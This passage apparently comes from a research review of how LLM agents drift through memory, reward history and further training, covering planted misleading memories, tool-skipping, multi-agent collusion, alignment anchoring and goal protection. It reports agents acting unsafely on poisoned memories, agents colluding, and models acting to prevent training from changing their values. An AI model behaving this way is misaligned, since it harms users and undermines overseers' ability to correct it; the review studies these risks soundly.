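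Shao and colleagues ran a broader test with memories they wrote themselves. In 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the memories favoured an action that had earned good feedback before but would now harm the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent whose soothing replies had been well received offered breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. Seven leading models made unsafe choices in an average of 71.8% of cases with these memories and in none without them. Telling the models to treat the memories as reference material lowered the average to 51.4%. Because the researchers supplied the memories, these figures show how strongly misleading memories can affect an agent, but not how often an agent would form them.

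An agent can do damage by treating an accurate memory about its user as a goal in tasks where it doesn't apply. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored facts about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about costs, then gave the agent professional tasks where these traits were irrelevant. For example, a note that somebody likes cheap holidays should not affect how many backups an agent makes of a hospital database. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, the stored traits worsened the tool settings agents chose at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories.

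### Learning to skip the calculator

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied agents that read the history of their own rewards before each decision. In one experiment, small language models solved mathematics problems either by running code, which cost 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, which cost 0.2. A correct answer was worth 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers had trained some of the models to use the code tool. They then gave each model easy problems, recorded its rewards in its context and tested it on hard problems. This is how one of the trained models changed:

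| Round | Used the tool on hard problems | Solved hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 45.2% |

Skipping the tool on easy problems was sensible. Using it lowers the reward by an extra half point, so on an easy problem it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, 10 percentage points are enough. The agent's mistake was to carry the habit of skipping the tool over to problems where using it was worthwhile. This was a change in the agent's means rather than its ends, and a bad one even by its own rewards.

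In the table, tool use fell by 16 percentage points in the first round, then by 9, 6, 5 and 5, much as a running average changes when all the new evidence points in one direction. Han and colleagues describe such changes as a tipping process, in which an agent suddenly switches to a new strategy, but the decline in the table doesn't look sudden.

Their experiment on collusion comes closer to showing a tipping point. Eight agents each chose whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% of their capital if at least four agents colluded and lost 20% otherwise, while agents who stayed out kept what they had. Without special training, 76.8% of the agents colluded. One training method reduced this to 57.1% and another to 35.7%, but the rates climbed again over three rounds as the agents saw what the others had done.

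The training was so fragile because the benefit of colluding depended on how many other agents joined in. Colluding is worthwhile on average if the chance that at least three of the other seven collude is above 50%. If each of them colludes independently 57.1% of the time, that chance is 87%. At 35.7% it is 48%, so one or two more colluders would be enough to make joining worthwhile. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and discouraged the rest. The agents' behaviour therefore depended heavily on what they expected each other to do, and they could have started colluding without valuing honesty any less.

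### Projections about long-running agents

These experiments cover at most a hundred rounds. The available accounts of agents that run for months are scenarios. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes could turn a mild preference into a strong one, and how biases that build up in memory could gradually lead it away from its original instructions. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the paper describes them only conceptually and doesn't measure how often they occur.

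*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a task success rate of 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for systems that have drifted. Rath obtained these figures by simulating 847 workflows, with assumptions about how the models behave, and didn't observe real agents. The figures reflect the simulation's assumptions about drift and can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Further training

Training changes a model's parameters, so deleting its memories does not undo the effects. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained on practice problems they generated themselves, and found that all of them had become less safe, even when the practice data contained nothing harmful. In the two models they followed through 200 training steps, the decline was gradual, unlike the service agent's collapse. An extra round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from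 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

How much a model's alignment changes depends heavily on the training method. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment, including safety and factual accuracy, before and after training on new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, caused the largest and fastest changes. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved task performance while changing alignment much less. This may be because imitation pulls the model toward everything about the examples, including their style and attitude to risk, while checking only the final answer doesn't constrain those traits.

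When a model becomes less safe as it keeps learning, some of the change may be a return to older behaviour rather than something picked up from recent experience. Safety training comes late in a model's development and modifies habits the model acquired from enormous amounts of text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) starts from evidence that later training can make an aligned model revert toward those habits. It finds that the training examples most likely to cause this are those that require the largest adjustment to the model, and proposes leaving them out.

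Developers can also hold a model close to its earlier behaviour while it learns. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) writes the aim of such training roughly as

loss = error on current preferences + λ × departure from earlier aligned behaviour

It also allows an optional term that draws on stored records of past preferences. λ sets the strength of the anchor. Suppose the earlier behaviour is at 0 on some scale, the new training data alone would move it to 1, and both terms are squared distances. Training then settles at 1/(1 + λ), so the model moves halfway when λ is 1 and a tenth of the way when λ is 9.

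The loss function is the same whether the new data contain an accident or a correction. A strong anchor protects the model from bad data, but it also makes the model slow to adapt when laws change or its developers discover a mistake. Large pseudo-counts have much the same effect on a preference learner. *Beyond Static Models* stresses that the target of alignment changes over time. A developer therefore has to decide which new data should override the anchor.

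### Evidence of goal protection

None of these experiments really tests whether a capable agent will protect its goal. The trading agents never had a chance to prevent a future change to their instructions. An agent that ignored the emails may have been following its prompt without caring what its goal would be next quarter. The agents with memories could have changed without foreseeing it, like the ignorant agent on Route 2.

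Other work gives some support to the prediction that capable agents will protect their goals. Arike and colleagues note that some trained models have acted to prevent training from altering their values. This is evidence that a language model can protect its goals, but not that capable agents do so in general.

The values in question came from training, while the trading goals came from a prompt. A single model could therefore give up a prompted goal after reading a misleading record and still resist a change to a value it acquired in training. The trading experiments provide little evidence about such values, and Arike and colleagues recommend studying them separately. Menon and colleagues also see a risk in making agents better at keeping their goals. Agents that lose track of a goal over a long task are poorly suited to sustained deception, and an agent without that weakness might also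 be harder to correct.
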